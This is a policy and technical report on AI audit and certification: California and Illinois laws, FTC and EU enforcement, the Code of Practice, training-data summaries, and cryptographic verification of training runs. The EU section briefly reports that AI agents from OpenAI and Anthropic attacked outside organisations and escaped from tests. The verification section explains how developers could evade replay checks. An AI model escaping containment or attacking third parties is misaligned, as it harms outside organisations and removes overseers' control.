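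Anyone may report misconduct through the agency's website. The agency may then investigate, and a violation is grounds for removal from the register and referral to the attorney general or another authority. Before removal, the auditor must get a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision. The law bars auditors from silencing or punishing employees who report violations.

These sanctions apply only to registered auditors. AB 1405 states no penalty for someone who never registers, so the register itself provides no way to punish the people the ban is aimed at. Prosecutors may still be able to act under California's unfair competition law, which lets them sue over unlawful business practices and seek up to $2,500 per violation. Those penalties could add up for a firm that sells many audits, but would be trivial for a single audit costing $300,000, the low end of AVERI's estimate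 for an AAL-1 review.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed the 2025 bill partly because AI auditing lacked common standards and rules of professional conduct. AB 1405 sets some conduct rules but leaves others to write the standards. It requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

### A state list without a state label

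SB 813 lets California recognise a verifier's expertise, and AB 1405 puts auditors' names on a list. Neither law sets a standard for models to meet or creates a label for them. A verifier could still issue its own certificate, using a standard it chose itself.

Under SB 813, the agency must state on its website that publishing the criteria doesn't mean the state recommends any AI system. AB 1405 requires a similar notice about auditors. But neither law explicitly forbids companies from implying that they have the state's approval, and neither requires the notice to appear in advertisements, where customers would be most likely to see it.

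If a designated organization has checked a model's defences against hacking, the developer might write that "a California-designated organization has verified our model". That may be literally true, but many customers would think that California had found the whole model safe. Official publicity could encourage the same mistake. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, says the law establishes independent evaluations that will help ensure AI stays safe, although the release also calls the framework voluntary.

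The title "independent verification organization" also lacks protection. SB 813 doesn't penalise an undesignated firm for using it, and the phrase is too descriptive to make a strong trademark. Once the first designations are public, buyers will at least have a list to check.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, which passed the legislature in May 2026, applies to companies that develop large models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Like California's earlier frontier AI law, it requires them to publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks. The bill adds a mandatory yearly audit, due to begin in 2028. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it, and by July Governor J.B. Pritzker had signalled that he would sign it.

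The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the audit report must cover whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, any material departures, the developer's internal controls, and the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs the report. State officials can see it, and the developer must publish a summary on its website.

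This keeps at least the largest developers from avoiding audits when they expect bad findings. It is also the closest match in US state law to AVERI's AAL-2, so a good result would show that the developer had followed its own framework, not that the model was safe or its training data licensed.

Earlier versions of California's 2025 frontier AI law required a yearly independent audit, as did earlier versions of bills on companion chatbots and health care, but the requirement was dropped from each. The Assembly committee suspected that legislators were reluctant to require audits before anyone had decided who was competent to do them. The new laws address that objection, and could make it easier to pass an audit requirement later.

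Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft in June 2026 that would combine the two approaches. A federal centre would license independent verification organizations, and large frontier developers would have to hire one twice a year. The centre could suspend or revoke licences and refer cases for prosecution. Virginia's HB 797 is more cautious and provides for a study of licensing rather than licences.

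| Measure | Must a developer have an audit? | Who may do it? | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | No | Designation is optional for auditors | Criteria for designation |
| California AB 1405 | No | Registered auditors, for covered audits from 2029 | Details of auditors, not audit reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly from 2028 for the largest developers | Third parties following accepted auditing standards | Summary of each audit |
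| Federal discussion draft | Yes, twice a year for the largest developers | Federally licensed organizations | Combined findings |
| White House accord | No legal duty | An external auditor or evaluator | No legal duty to publish |

The White House accord that six technology chiefs signed in September 2026 is the loosest of these arrangements. It also covers internal controls and a board committee, the Associated Press reported, but it has no legal force. A company could hire an undemanding auditor, or dismiss a demanding one, without breaking any statute. However, the signatories include nearly all the leading American developers, so the accord covers more frontier models than a label that only small companies want. If a signatory falsely told customers that an outside auditor had reviewed its models, older advertising laws would apply.

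### Pursuing a false certificate

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that could affect their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. The agency used this law against TRUSTe, a certifier that misdescribed its own checks, and can also use it against a company that claims a certificate it doesn't have.

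The FTC's 2019 decision against Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, involved such a claim. The company had joined Privacy Shield, a programme in which businesses certified to the US Department of Commerce that they protected personal data from Europe. Its certification lapsed in May 2018, but it kept claiming to participate until at least November. The FTC ruled that this was deceptive. The company was bankrupt and didn't contest the case, so the FTC didn't have to resolve any difficult arguments about what customers would have understood.

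The order prohibited further false claims about the programme but imposed no fine. This is normal for a first violation of Section 5, which makes the law a weak deterrent by itself. An imitator under such an order loses the benefit of the label but may keep what it has already earned. The order also imposed a much harsher remedy, requiring Cambridge Analytica to destroy the Facebook data it had collected by deception and any algorithms derived from it. For an AI developer, destroying a model could cost far more than any fine. But the FTC imposed that remedy because of how the company had obtained the data, not because its certificate had lapsed.

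A newer FTC rule, in force since April 2024, has stronger penalties. It bans false claims of endorsement by a government body or another business, and a company that knows or should know it is breaking the rule can face a civil penalty of more than $50,000 per violation. A developer that put a forged Fairly Trained badge on its website, or invented an approval from the state of California, would risk this penalty. The rule partly fills the gap in the Californian laws, which disclaim endorsement but do not ban false claims of it.

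Customers can sometimes sue as well. *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011) concerned locks labelled "Made in U.S.A." that contained foreign parts or were partly made abroad. The manufacturer argued that buyers had lost nothing because the locks worked. The California Supreme Court held that buyers who wouldn't have bought the locks without the label had lost money, and recognised that people may care how a product was made as well as how well it performs. A company that bought a chatbot because of a false "licensed data" label could make much the same argument, even if the chatbot worked well.

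Vague claims such as "responsibly trained" are harder to challenge. The FTC's Green Guides for environmental advertising advise companies not to use a seal without making clear what it certifies, because customers will assume it covers more than it does. The same advice would suit a badge reading "safety tested", but the guides don't cover AI and aren't binding by themselves.

A false training claim is also hard to prove, because the evidence is usually inside the developer, whereas anyone could compare Cambridge Analytica's claim with the Commerce Department's records. The FTC, unlike Fairly Trained, can compel a company to hand over documents, but it first needs a reason to investigate. A whistleblower could provide one. AB 1405 protects an auditor's employees who report the auditor's violations to the state attorney general, but it doesn't protect a developer's engineer who knows which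 books went into the model.

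## The EU: CE marking and the list of code signatories

California's new laws create no label for AI models. In the European Union, the AI Act will extend the CE mark, the official product label found on toys, laptops and kettles, to high-risk AI systems such as software that ranks job applicants. General-purpose models can't carry the mark, but their developers can sign a voluntary code of practice, and the European Commission publishes the signatories' names.

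### A mark that most providers will award themselves

A manufacturer that puts the CE mark on a product declares that the product meets every EU law requiring the mark, and takes legal responsibility for that claim. It can then sell the product throughout the EU. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 48* applies the general CE marking rules in Article 30 of Regulation 765/2008 to AI. Those rules allow the mark only on products for which an EU law provides it, and ban other signs that could mislead people about its meaning. A developer therefore can't put the mark on a general-purpose model as such, but a hiring tool that a company builds on that model does get the mark.

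The CE mark covers part of a system's training. Article 10 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep track of where their data came from and to look for biases in it. The article doesn't require a licence for the data, so a CE mark on a hiring tool wouldn't show that any author had given permission.

Providers can obtain the CE mark by two routes. In one, called internal control, the provider checks its own quality management, technical documents and development process against the Act and signs a declaration, with no outside party involved. The resulting mark is a self-declaration with legal consequences, not a certification label. The European Commission's *Article 43* prescribes this route for points 2 to 8 of the Act's list of high-risk uses, which cover critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, policing, migration and justice.

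The other route goes through a notified body, a certifier that a national authority has approved and reported to the Commission. Providers of biometric systems, such as remote identification and emotion recognition, must use this route unless they have fully applied official European standards, in which case they may choose internal control. For systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. AI built into a medical device or another regulated product follows the procedure for that product, which often already involves a notified body.

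The European Commission's *Annex VII* requires the notified body to examine the provider's quality management and the system's technical documentation. It also gives the notified body a right to full access to the training data and, if its other checks aren't enough, to the trained model. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor, by contrast, may never see any data. But this right will help few buyers, because most high-risk systems never reach a notified body. The organizations preparing to assess biometric systems also aren't ready. BSI is still running its pilot. Biometric Update reports that the Dutch accreditation body approved the German testing company DEKRA for this work in March 2026, but that DEKRA hasn't announced a designation.

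Buyers can tell from the CE mark which route a provider took. If a notified body took part, its identification number must follow the mark and must also appear in advertising that mentions the mark, according to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.48*. A CE mark without a number on a hiring tool means the provider approved its own product. A substantial modification requires a new assessment unless the provider planned and documented the change beforehand, as the German engineering association VDE explains. This rule addresses the problem of old certificates being used for new versions, but under internal control the provider decides whether a change is substantial.

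None of this applies yet. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the main requirements to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, a CE mark on a device that contains AI is evidence that the device complies with other laws, such as those on medical devices or radio equipment.

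### Penalties and detection

Under Article 99, a provider that puts the CE mark on a high-risk system without meeting the requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover. The limit is the higher of the two for large companies and the lower for small ones. A company with a turnover of €2 billion risks up to €60 million, while a start-up with a turnover of €2 million risks up to €60,000. If a false mark earned the start-up €100,000, it would still have €40,000 left after the maximum fine.

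Authorities have other powers that matter more to a small imitator. They can order a provider to correct a wrongful mark and, if it doesn't, take the system off the market. Regulation 765/2008 also requires member states to penalise misuse of the mark and allows them to make serious misuse a crime.

National authorities find wrongful marks through inspections, complaints and the reports that providers must file after serious incidents. They can demand the technical documentation and access to the training data and, under stricter conditions, the source code. The Commission's AI Office does this work for systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, and can inspect premises and interview people there, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. These powers go far beyond Fairly Trained's, but authorities generally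 use them after a product is on sale and can examine only a small share of products.

### Silicone implants and face masks

The worst known abuse of a CE mark involved a hidden ingredient, which is as hard for customers to detect as hidden training data. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse sold breast implants with the CE mark, supported by the German notified body TÜV Rheinland. In March 2010 French authorities found that the company had been using industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. TÜV Rheinland had announced all eight of its visits to the factory between 1998 and 2008.

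Elisabeth Schmitt, a patient, sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that it would have discovered the deception if it had checked delivery notes and invoices. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records. The body had to act only if it had evidence that a device might not comply. The EU has since made surprise audits compulsory for notified bodies that assess higher-risk medical devices. The AI Act provides for periodic audits but doesn't explicitly require surprise ones. To avoid TÜV Rheinland's mistake, an auditor of training data would compare the developer's list of datasets with its download logs and its payments to data suppliers.

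During the 2020 shortage of protective masks, the European Safety Federation, a trade association, published examples of suspect certificates that sellers were using to support CE marks. Some came from real organisations that had no authority to assess protective equipment. Buyers could have discovered this by looking up the organisation's official scope, but hospitals in a hurry didn't always do so.

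These cases show how false CE marks get past buyers and certifiers, but not how common false marks are. A fair estimate would require inspectors to test products at random, but they usually focus, sensibly, on products they already suspect.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are open to all developers of general-purpose models, while a third, on safety and security, concerns only the most capable models. In September 2026, the Commission listed 21 full signatories in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a far more powerful group than Fairly Trained's thirteen certification holders. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

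Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it obeys the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. It complained in 2025 that other parts of the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The law firm Paul, Weiss points out that the Code describes itself as guidance that creates no new obligations, but Kaplan's objection is understandable, because a general legal duty leaves a company more freedom than a detailed account of how to fulfil it. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and ByteDance aren't on the list either.

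The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than it offers developers who prove compliance in another way. Signatories also sit on a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the Code. Under the Act, only official European standards create a legal presumption of compliance, so *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) overstates the benefit of signing when it says that signing creates a "presumption of compliance". Developers may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but signing it without following it does not demonstrate compliance.

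A signatory to the transparency chapter fills in a standard form for each model, covering where the training data came from, how the developer obtained and selected it, and how much energy training used. The public doesn't see most of the form, which goes to the AI Office on request or to companies that build on the model. The copyright chapter commits developers to respect machine-readable refusals by website owners and to keep their crawlers away from known piracy sites. It doesn't require a licence for other material, so a developer can follow the chapter fully and still fail Fairly Trained's test.

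Under the safety chapter, developers write a safety framework and send the AI Office a report on each model's risks and tests. They must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exception could become an easy excuse, because few organisations can test a frontier model.

Martino Lena objects that the Code leaves many judgments to developers. When GPT-6 Astra refused a dangerous request during a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have helped. This choice was cautious and OpenAI disclosed it, but another developer could count refusals as failures and report a much less alarming score. She proposes a public list of such choices so that the AI Office can compare them.

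The Code may also ask for less than the law does. A member of the European Parliament complained that the Code seems to exempt developers from providing some of the information the Act requires about the energy used to develop a model. The European Ombudswoman took up the complaint with the Commission, according to her office's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*.

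The Commission says companies can sign the Code by emailing a form, but its description of the Code includes no procedure for expelling a signatory. Kroet (2025) reported 26 signatories at the launch, five more than in September 2026. The Commission's list includes no reason for the difference, so a buyer can't tell whether the missing companies withdrew, closed or broke the rules. Fairly Trained's list has the same fault.

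The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans traders from falsely telling consumers that they have signed a code of conduct, and it probably covers this code. It also bans displaying a trust mark without authorisation, so it could apply to a forged Fairly Trained badge in Europe. The directive protects only consumers, so a bank misled into buying a chatbot would have to rely on another law.

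### Training summaries that outsiders can grade but not verify

Developers must publish a training summary whether or not they have signed the code. This requirement already applies to models released since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until 2 August 2027. The European Commission's six-page template covers public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, users' data and synthetic data. To protect trade secrets, it requires less detail about some sources than others, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

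For scraped data, the developer must list the websites that supplied the most, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. For a large company, this means the top 10% of web domains by volume. A newspaper with a big archive can check whether its site is listed, but a developer may have copied a small poetry magazine's site without having to name it. The template also includes a question about whether the developer bought licences from rights holders, but the developer doesn't have to name them.

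A summary that lists scraped news sites can disprove a claim that a model was trained only on licensed data, but a summary that lists none can't confirm it. According to the Act's preamble, the AI Office is expected to check that developers have met their duties, but not to go through the training data work by work for copyright violations.

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) develops 242 checks for these documents. Four qualities, such as clarity and completeness, make up a grade for transparency. Accessibility and ease of understanding make up a grade for usefulness to people who want to enforce their rights. A good grade means that the developer has written an informative document, but the researchers can't check whether it is true because they have no training data to compare it with.

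In January 2026 they found only five summaries. By 2 December, their AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80, 64 of them with grades, which run from A+ to F.

| Model | Developer | Signed the Code? | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | No | A | A+ |
| FIBO | Bria AI | Yes | B+ | A+ |
| Firefly | Adobe | No | C+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | Yes | C+ | C |
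| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Yes | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | Safety chapter only | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | Yes | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | No | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | No | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | Yes | D | F |

Developers that signed the Code did not reliably write better summaries. Meta, which refused to sign, got the same grades for Muse Spark as Anthropic, which signed, got for Claude Opus 5. Of the 64 summaries, the best came from Pleias, a small French developer, and the worst from Microsoft, and both companies signed. The projects with the highest grades tend to be small or open, and perhaps have less to hide.

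The AI Accountability Lab also lists 46 models, all from signatories, that should have a summary but don't appear to, according to its preliminary analysis. This shows that a company can stay on the Commission's list while apparently neglecting a basic legal duty. It doesn't show that signatories behave worse than other companies, because the researchers may have searched signatories' products more thoroughly. Models from the Chinese company Alibaba, for instance, appear on none of the lab's lists.

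### What a signature is worth under enforcement

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order changes and, in extreme cases, have a model withdrawn from the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be €600 million for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion.

The first requests for information went out in late August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) gives the date as 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, which must be too late, because Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Some of the requests concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Others, according to Mondaq, went to more than 30 companies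 that had neither published detailed training summaries nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

Talking to the regulator seems to bring some benefit. According to Nemko Digital's *EU orders leading AI labs to detail security practices*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that some developers received no request because they had already been in close dialogue. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the code, and both had told the Commission about their agents' attacks on outside organisations before making them public. But the AI Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient and still sent them formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

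Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked the two companies for more information about how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in response. No fine or withdrawal of a model appears to have followed by early December.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped from tests. But the Act also requires developers of the most capable models to manage security risks, and a company that can't contain a model in a test may have neglected that duty. If the narrower reading prevails, the AI Office could do little about a dangerous unreleased model, even one from a signatory.

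In August 2025 a signature was a modest signal, because the company accepted a detailed set of practices a year before anyone could fine it for ignoring the Act. Now every developer on the EU market must obey the law anyway. In Spence's terms, signing fails as a signal because emailing a form is as easy for a careless developer as for a careful one. Buyers can still learn from a signature how a company has promised to comply. A signatory to the safety chapter has committed itself to using outside evaluators in most cases, while Meta may choose another method. This is useful to buyers, but they would learn more from the evaluators' reports.

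The AI Office could make the list more informative by checking what signatories tell it and publishing the results. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, argues that the most demanding duties still depend on developers' own declarations and calls on the EU to build the capacity to verify them. Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories.

Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous channel through which engineers and contractors can already report the general-purpose model developers they work for. Companies that build on a model can file a formal complaint about its training summary or copyright policy. The AI Office's public complaints tool doesn't cover the duties of general-purpose model developers, so a novelist can't use it to complain about a training summary, even though the summaries exist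 partly for her benefit.

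## Training Witnesses: proving what data a model was trained on

Researchers can grade an EU training summary for clarity, but without a record of the training run they can't tell whether the summary is true. The surest check would be to repeat the run with the declared data and see whether it produces the same model, but this is far too expensive for a frontier model. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips to train its 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B, and *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites estimates of $60–120 million for a run of that size. A certifier therefore needs a training record that is hard to fake and can be checked for much less money.

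### Checking one update at a time

Training consists of a long series of small updates. Before update *i*, the model has weights *θ*ᵢ. The training program also keeps an optimizer state *s*ᵢ, mostly running averages of earlier changes, which affects how far each weight moves next. The program takes a batch of data *d*ᵢ and computes new weights and a new state:

(*θ*ᵢ₊₁, *s*ᵢ₊₁) = *f*(*θ*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ, *d*ᵢ)

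Here *f* is the update rule. Anyone with the three inputs can redo this update and compare the results. If every update in the record is correct, and each starts where the previous one ended, the final model must have come from the recorded data and the starting weights. A verifier without the resources to redo all the updates can redo a random sample.

Storing all the inputs would be a problem, since one copy of Llama 3.1 405B's weights takes up about 810 gigabytes. Most schemes therefore record digests, short strings that change if any part of a file changes. A digest also works as a commitment, because if a developer records the digest of one batch and later presents a more acceptable batch in its place, the digests won't match.

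### Proof of learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) turned this idea into a scheme. The developer logs the weights at various points in the run, the data used between those points, signatures of that data, and the settings. A verifier then repeats some of the logged steps. Chips round numbers slightly differently, so even a correct repetition may not give identical weights. The verifier therefore accepts any result within a small distance *ε* of the logged one, as *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) explains.

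This tolerance leaves some room for cheating, and later research showed that some early schemes would accept forged records. Newer designs make the chips round identically, so a repeated step has to match to the last bit. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that identical rounding and record-keeping together added 13% to 50% to the time taken to fine-tune a seven-billion-parameter model.

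A developer can let anyone check how a model was trained by publishing everything needed to repeat the training, though few commercial developers would publish this much. *OPEN-1B* (2026) presents a language model released with its complete training data, its weights at every hundredth step, and software that repeats any step exactly on an ordinary computer. The arithmetic needed for exact repetition made the main calculations several times slower. Partly for that reason, the model was trained on only about a tenth as much text as the comparable OLMo 2 1B, and it scores lower on standard tests.

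### Proof of training data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a proof of training data as any procedure that convinces a verifier which data produced a given set of weights. In the paper's version, the developer commits in advance to a random seed, the number from which a program derives its random choices. The verifier also checks for a short-lived effect of training, in which a model does unusually well on text it has just seen. If weights saved on Tuesday show no such effect for text the developer says it used on Monday night, the claim is doubtful.

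These tests caught every attack on proof of learning known at the time. But a model can show the effect for all the declared text and also have been trained on a pirated novel. Liu and Sharma (2026) found in *Training Witnesses* that the method did not reliably detect such additions, which a certifier of licensed data needs to find.

### Zero-knowledge proofs and their cost

*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) defines a zero-knowledge proof of training as a proof that a developer trained a model correctly on a committed dataset, without revealing anything else about the data or the model. The developer rewrites the training as an enormous set of equations and proves that its secret numbers satisfy them all.

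The verifier needs to do little computation because a random test can expose an error in a huge calculation. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, *A* and *B*, takes a billion multiplications by the standard method. To check a claimed product *C*, a verifier can choose a vector *x* of 1,000 random numbers and compare *A*(*Bx*) with *Cx*, which takes three million multiplications. If *C* is wrong, the two results almost always differ. Zero-knowledge proofs use more elaborate tests that also keep the matrices hidden.

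The developer's part takes a lot of time and memory. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of low-rank fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. (Low-rank fine-tuning trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged.) At four minutes per step, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take about 28 days. Proving one step for a seven-billion-parameter model uses about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, so the program has to work through the model layer by layer.

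Proving the training of a whole network is harder still. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that takes about 15 minutes for each training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network. Even that network was a simplified version with ten million parameters, according to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024).

If these proofs took little enough computation, they would suit a training label very well. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that fails if the developer swaps in a prohibited document or exceeds a quota, and that reveals only whether the developer kept to its data policy. In the ZkAudit scheme, summarised in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the developer first commits to its data and weights, and auditors decide afterwards what to check. But *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End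 AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that zero-knowledge proofs of training usually reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

Liang and colleagues avoid most of the computation by testing the finished model instead of proving how it was trained. The developer commits to the model's weights, an auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. Proving the main calculations for 512 tokens takes 41–59 seconds for models with just over a billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. An auditor could choose a page from a novel and treat a suspiciously good prediction as a sign that the model had memorised it. An ordinary score would be only weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on the page, as would a failure to recite it.

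Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think proofs for frontier training are possible. They cite an estimate that existing methods would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000, and propose to prove only randomly chosen parts of the run. Devices on the network between the computers would independently record the traffic, to stop a developer from inventing a run. They estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training, not counting the proofs themselves. Nobody has built the system yet, but they estimate that a prototype could be ready in about three years.

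### How Training Witnesses records a run

Liu and Sharma's method, published in September 2026, also checks random updates, but already works on small language models. It involves three parties. The trainer is the developer's training program, which may be untrustworthy. The prover is a program that runs alongside the trainer and records what it does. The verifier can be anyone who has that record and the starting weights. Because the trainer could tamper with most of the prover, the record's security depends on a small protected part, the attesting program, which signs every entry.

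Before training starts, the prover records digests of the starting weights, the optimizer state and the update rule, together with a single-use number that identifies this attempt. It also measures the size of the update rule, because a developer could otherwise hide training data in the rule's code instead of declaring it.

For each update, the procedure is then as follows:

1. The prover records a fingerprint of the weights and digests of the optimizer state and the batch.
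2. The trainer carries out the update, and the prover records the new fingerprint and the new optimizer digest.
3. The attesting program draws a random number that depends on everything recorded so far. If the number falls below a fixed rate, such as 1%, the prover must replay the update.
4. In a replay, the prover restores the old weights and optimizer state and applies the declared rule to the recorded batch. It compares the fingerprint, the whole optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight with what the trainer produced.
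5. The attesting program adds a digest of the previous entry, signs the new one, and never uses the same signing key again.

The trainer has to commit to its result before the draw, so it can't behave honestly only when a replay is coming. Since each entry contains a digest of the one before, nobody can alter, remove or insert an entry later without breaking the chain.

The replays happen on the developer's machines, so the verifier doesn't repeat any training. It checks the signatures and the chain, the random draws, and the results of the replays. It also checks that each update starts from the state where the previous one ended. If a developer leaves an update out of the record, the next update's starting weights won't match, which exposes an omission that an auditor sampling the developer's list of datasets would miss.

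### Fingerprints and searches

Computing an ordinary digest of billions of weights after every update would slow training, so the prover multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, much narrower matrix *Q* and records a digest of the result.

Suppose a row of the weight matrix contains only the numbers 3 and 5, and *Q* consists of 0.6 and 0.8. The row's fingerprint is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.8. If an attacker changes the 3 to a 4, the result becomes 6.4 and no longer matches. To keep it at 5.8, the attacker has to change both weights, for example to 7 and 2. In general, if *Q* has *l* columns, an attacker has to change at least *l* + 1 weights in the same row to keep that row's fingerprint unchanged. A verifier can also apply *Q* to a finished model to check that the model belongs to the record.

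The prover also records a small digest of every passage of a fixed length in each batch. Unlike an EU training summary, this record would let a novelist check for specific passages of her book. She could compute the same digests for those passages and search the record for them. A match means the developer trained on that passage, and no match means it isn't in the recorded data.

### Completeness and soundness

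Liu and Sharma prove two properties of the method. Completeness means that a verifier always accepts an honest record. If *I* is the number of false updates in the record, and the final model belongs to it, then

Pr(verifier accepts | *I* = 0) = 1

Soundness means that a verifier is unlikely to accept a false record. If *ε* is the greatest chance that a single false update escapes detection, then

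Pr(verifier accepts | *I* ≥ *k*) ≤ *ε*ᵏ

The chance that a verifier accepts an honest record with somebody else's model attached is also negligible. All of this assumes that nobody can forge the digests or signatures, or tamper with the attesting program.

In a simplified version, a replay always exposes a false update. If the prover replays each update with probability *p*, a false update goes undetected with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* false updates all go undetected with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

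| False updates | All escape at *p* = 0.1% | All escape at *p* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99% |
| 10 | 99% | 90% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | Practically never |

In the invented licensed-data example, a certifier had to catch 27.5% of imitators to deter them. At *p* = 1%, replay reaches that rate once a developer makes 32 false updates. At *p* = 0.1%, reaching it takes more than 320 false updates.

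Random replay is therefore good at catching large-scale cheating but bad at protecting a single author. Suppose a novel has 130,000 tokens and a batch has four million. At *p* = 1%, a developer could hide 30 pirated novels in one false update and go undetected 99% of the time. But 200,000 novels would fill 6,500 batches, and the developer would almost certainly be caught. Searching the record wouldn't help the 30 novelists, because the entry for the false update would contain digests of the innocent text the developer claimed to have used.

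A certifier should rely mainly on random sampling to choose which updates to replay, because a dishonest developer can choose a method of cheating that looks ordinary. *ReplayAudit* tested a method that favors suspicious updates. It ranked updates by unusual changes in the model's error and weights, then sampled mostly from the top 15%. In six tests with five tampered updates each, this group contained 9 of the 15 updates with a quadrupled learning rate (a setting that controls the size of each change), but only one of the 15 skipped updates. On a smaller model, the method took 49% or 67% less time than random sampling to check for quadrupled learning rates, but 38% more to check for skipped updates.

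A developer that fails could also start again and hope for a luckier draw. To prevent this, Liu and Sharma's rules treat an abandoned run as a rejection. Liu and Sharma write that, at *p* = 1%, a cheating developer would need 100 full training runs on average to get a valid record. But by the simplified formula, the average depends on the number of false updates. It is 1.1 runs for ten false updates, 2.7 for 100 and about 23,000 for 1,000. The rule on abandoned runs is therefore important, although a certifier would also have to allow for honest runs that crash.

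### Where the formal guarantee is weaker

The simplified formula is more optimistic than the guarantee that Liu and Sharma prove. In a replay, their prover compares only the fingerprint and one random weight. An attacker could therefore keep the optimizer state correct and change the weights only in ways that leave the fingerprint unchanged, as in the change from 3 and 5 to 7 and 2.

If such a change affects 1% of the weights, a replay has only a 1% chance of picking one of them. With *p* = 1%, the chance of catching one false update falls to 0.01%, and the chance that 1,000 false updates all go undetected is 90%, compared with 0.004% in the table.

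Someone who simply trains on undeclared novels wouldn't get this advantage, because the novels would normally change the optimizer state too, and a replay compares all of it. The attacker would have to find a change to the weights that teaches the model what the attacker wants, matches the fingerprint and leaves the optimizer state as the declared data would have left it. Experiments are needed to find out whether anyone can do this in practice.

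### Tests on small models

Liu and Sharma trained models with between 100 million and about two billion parameters. In one set of tests, they replaced, added or removed training text while the prover replayed 1% of updates. They report near-certain detection for any amount of text that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model (plant unwanted behaviour in it). Detection rates closely matched their calculations. But they spread the tampering evenly over the run. A developer that packed the same text into a few batches would make fewer false updates and have a better chance of escaping detection.

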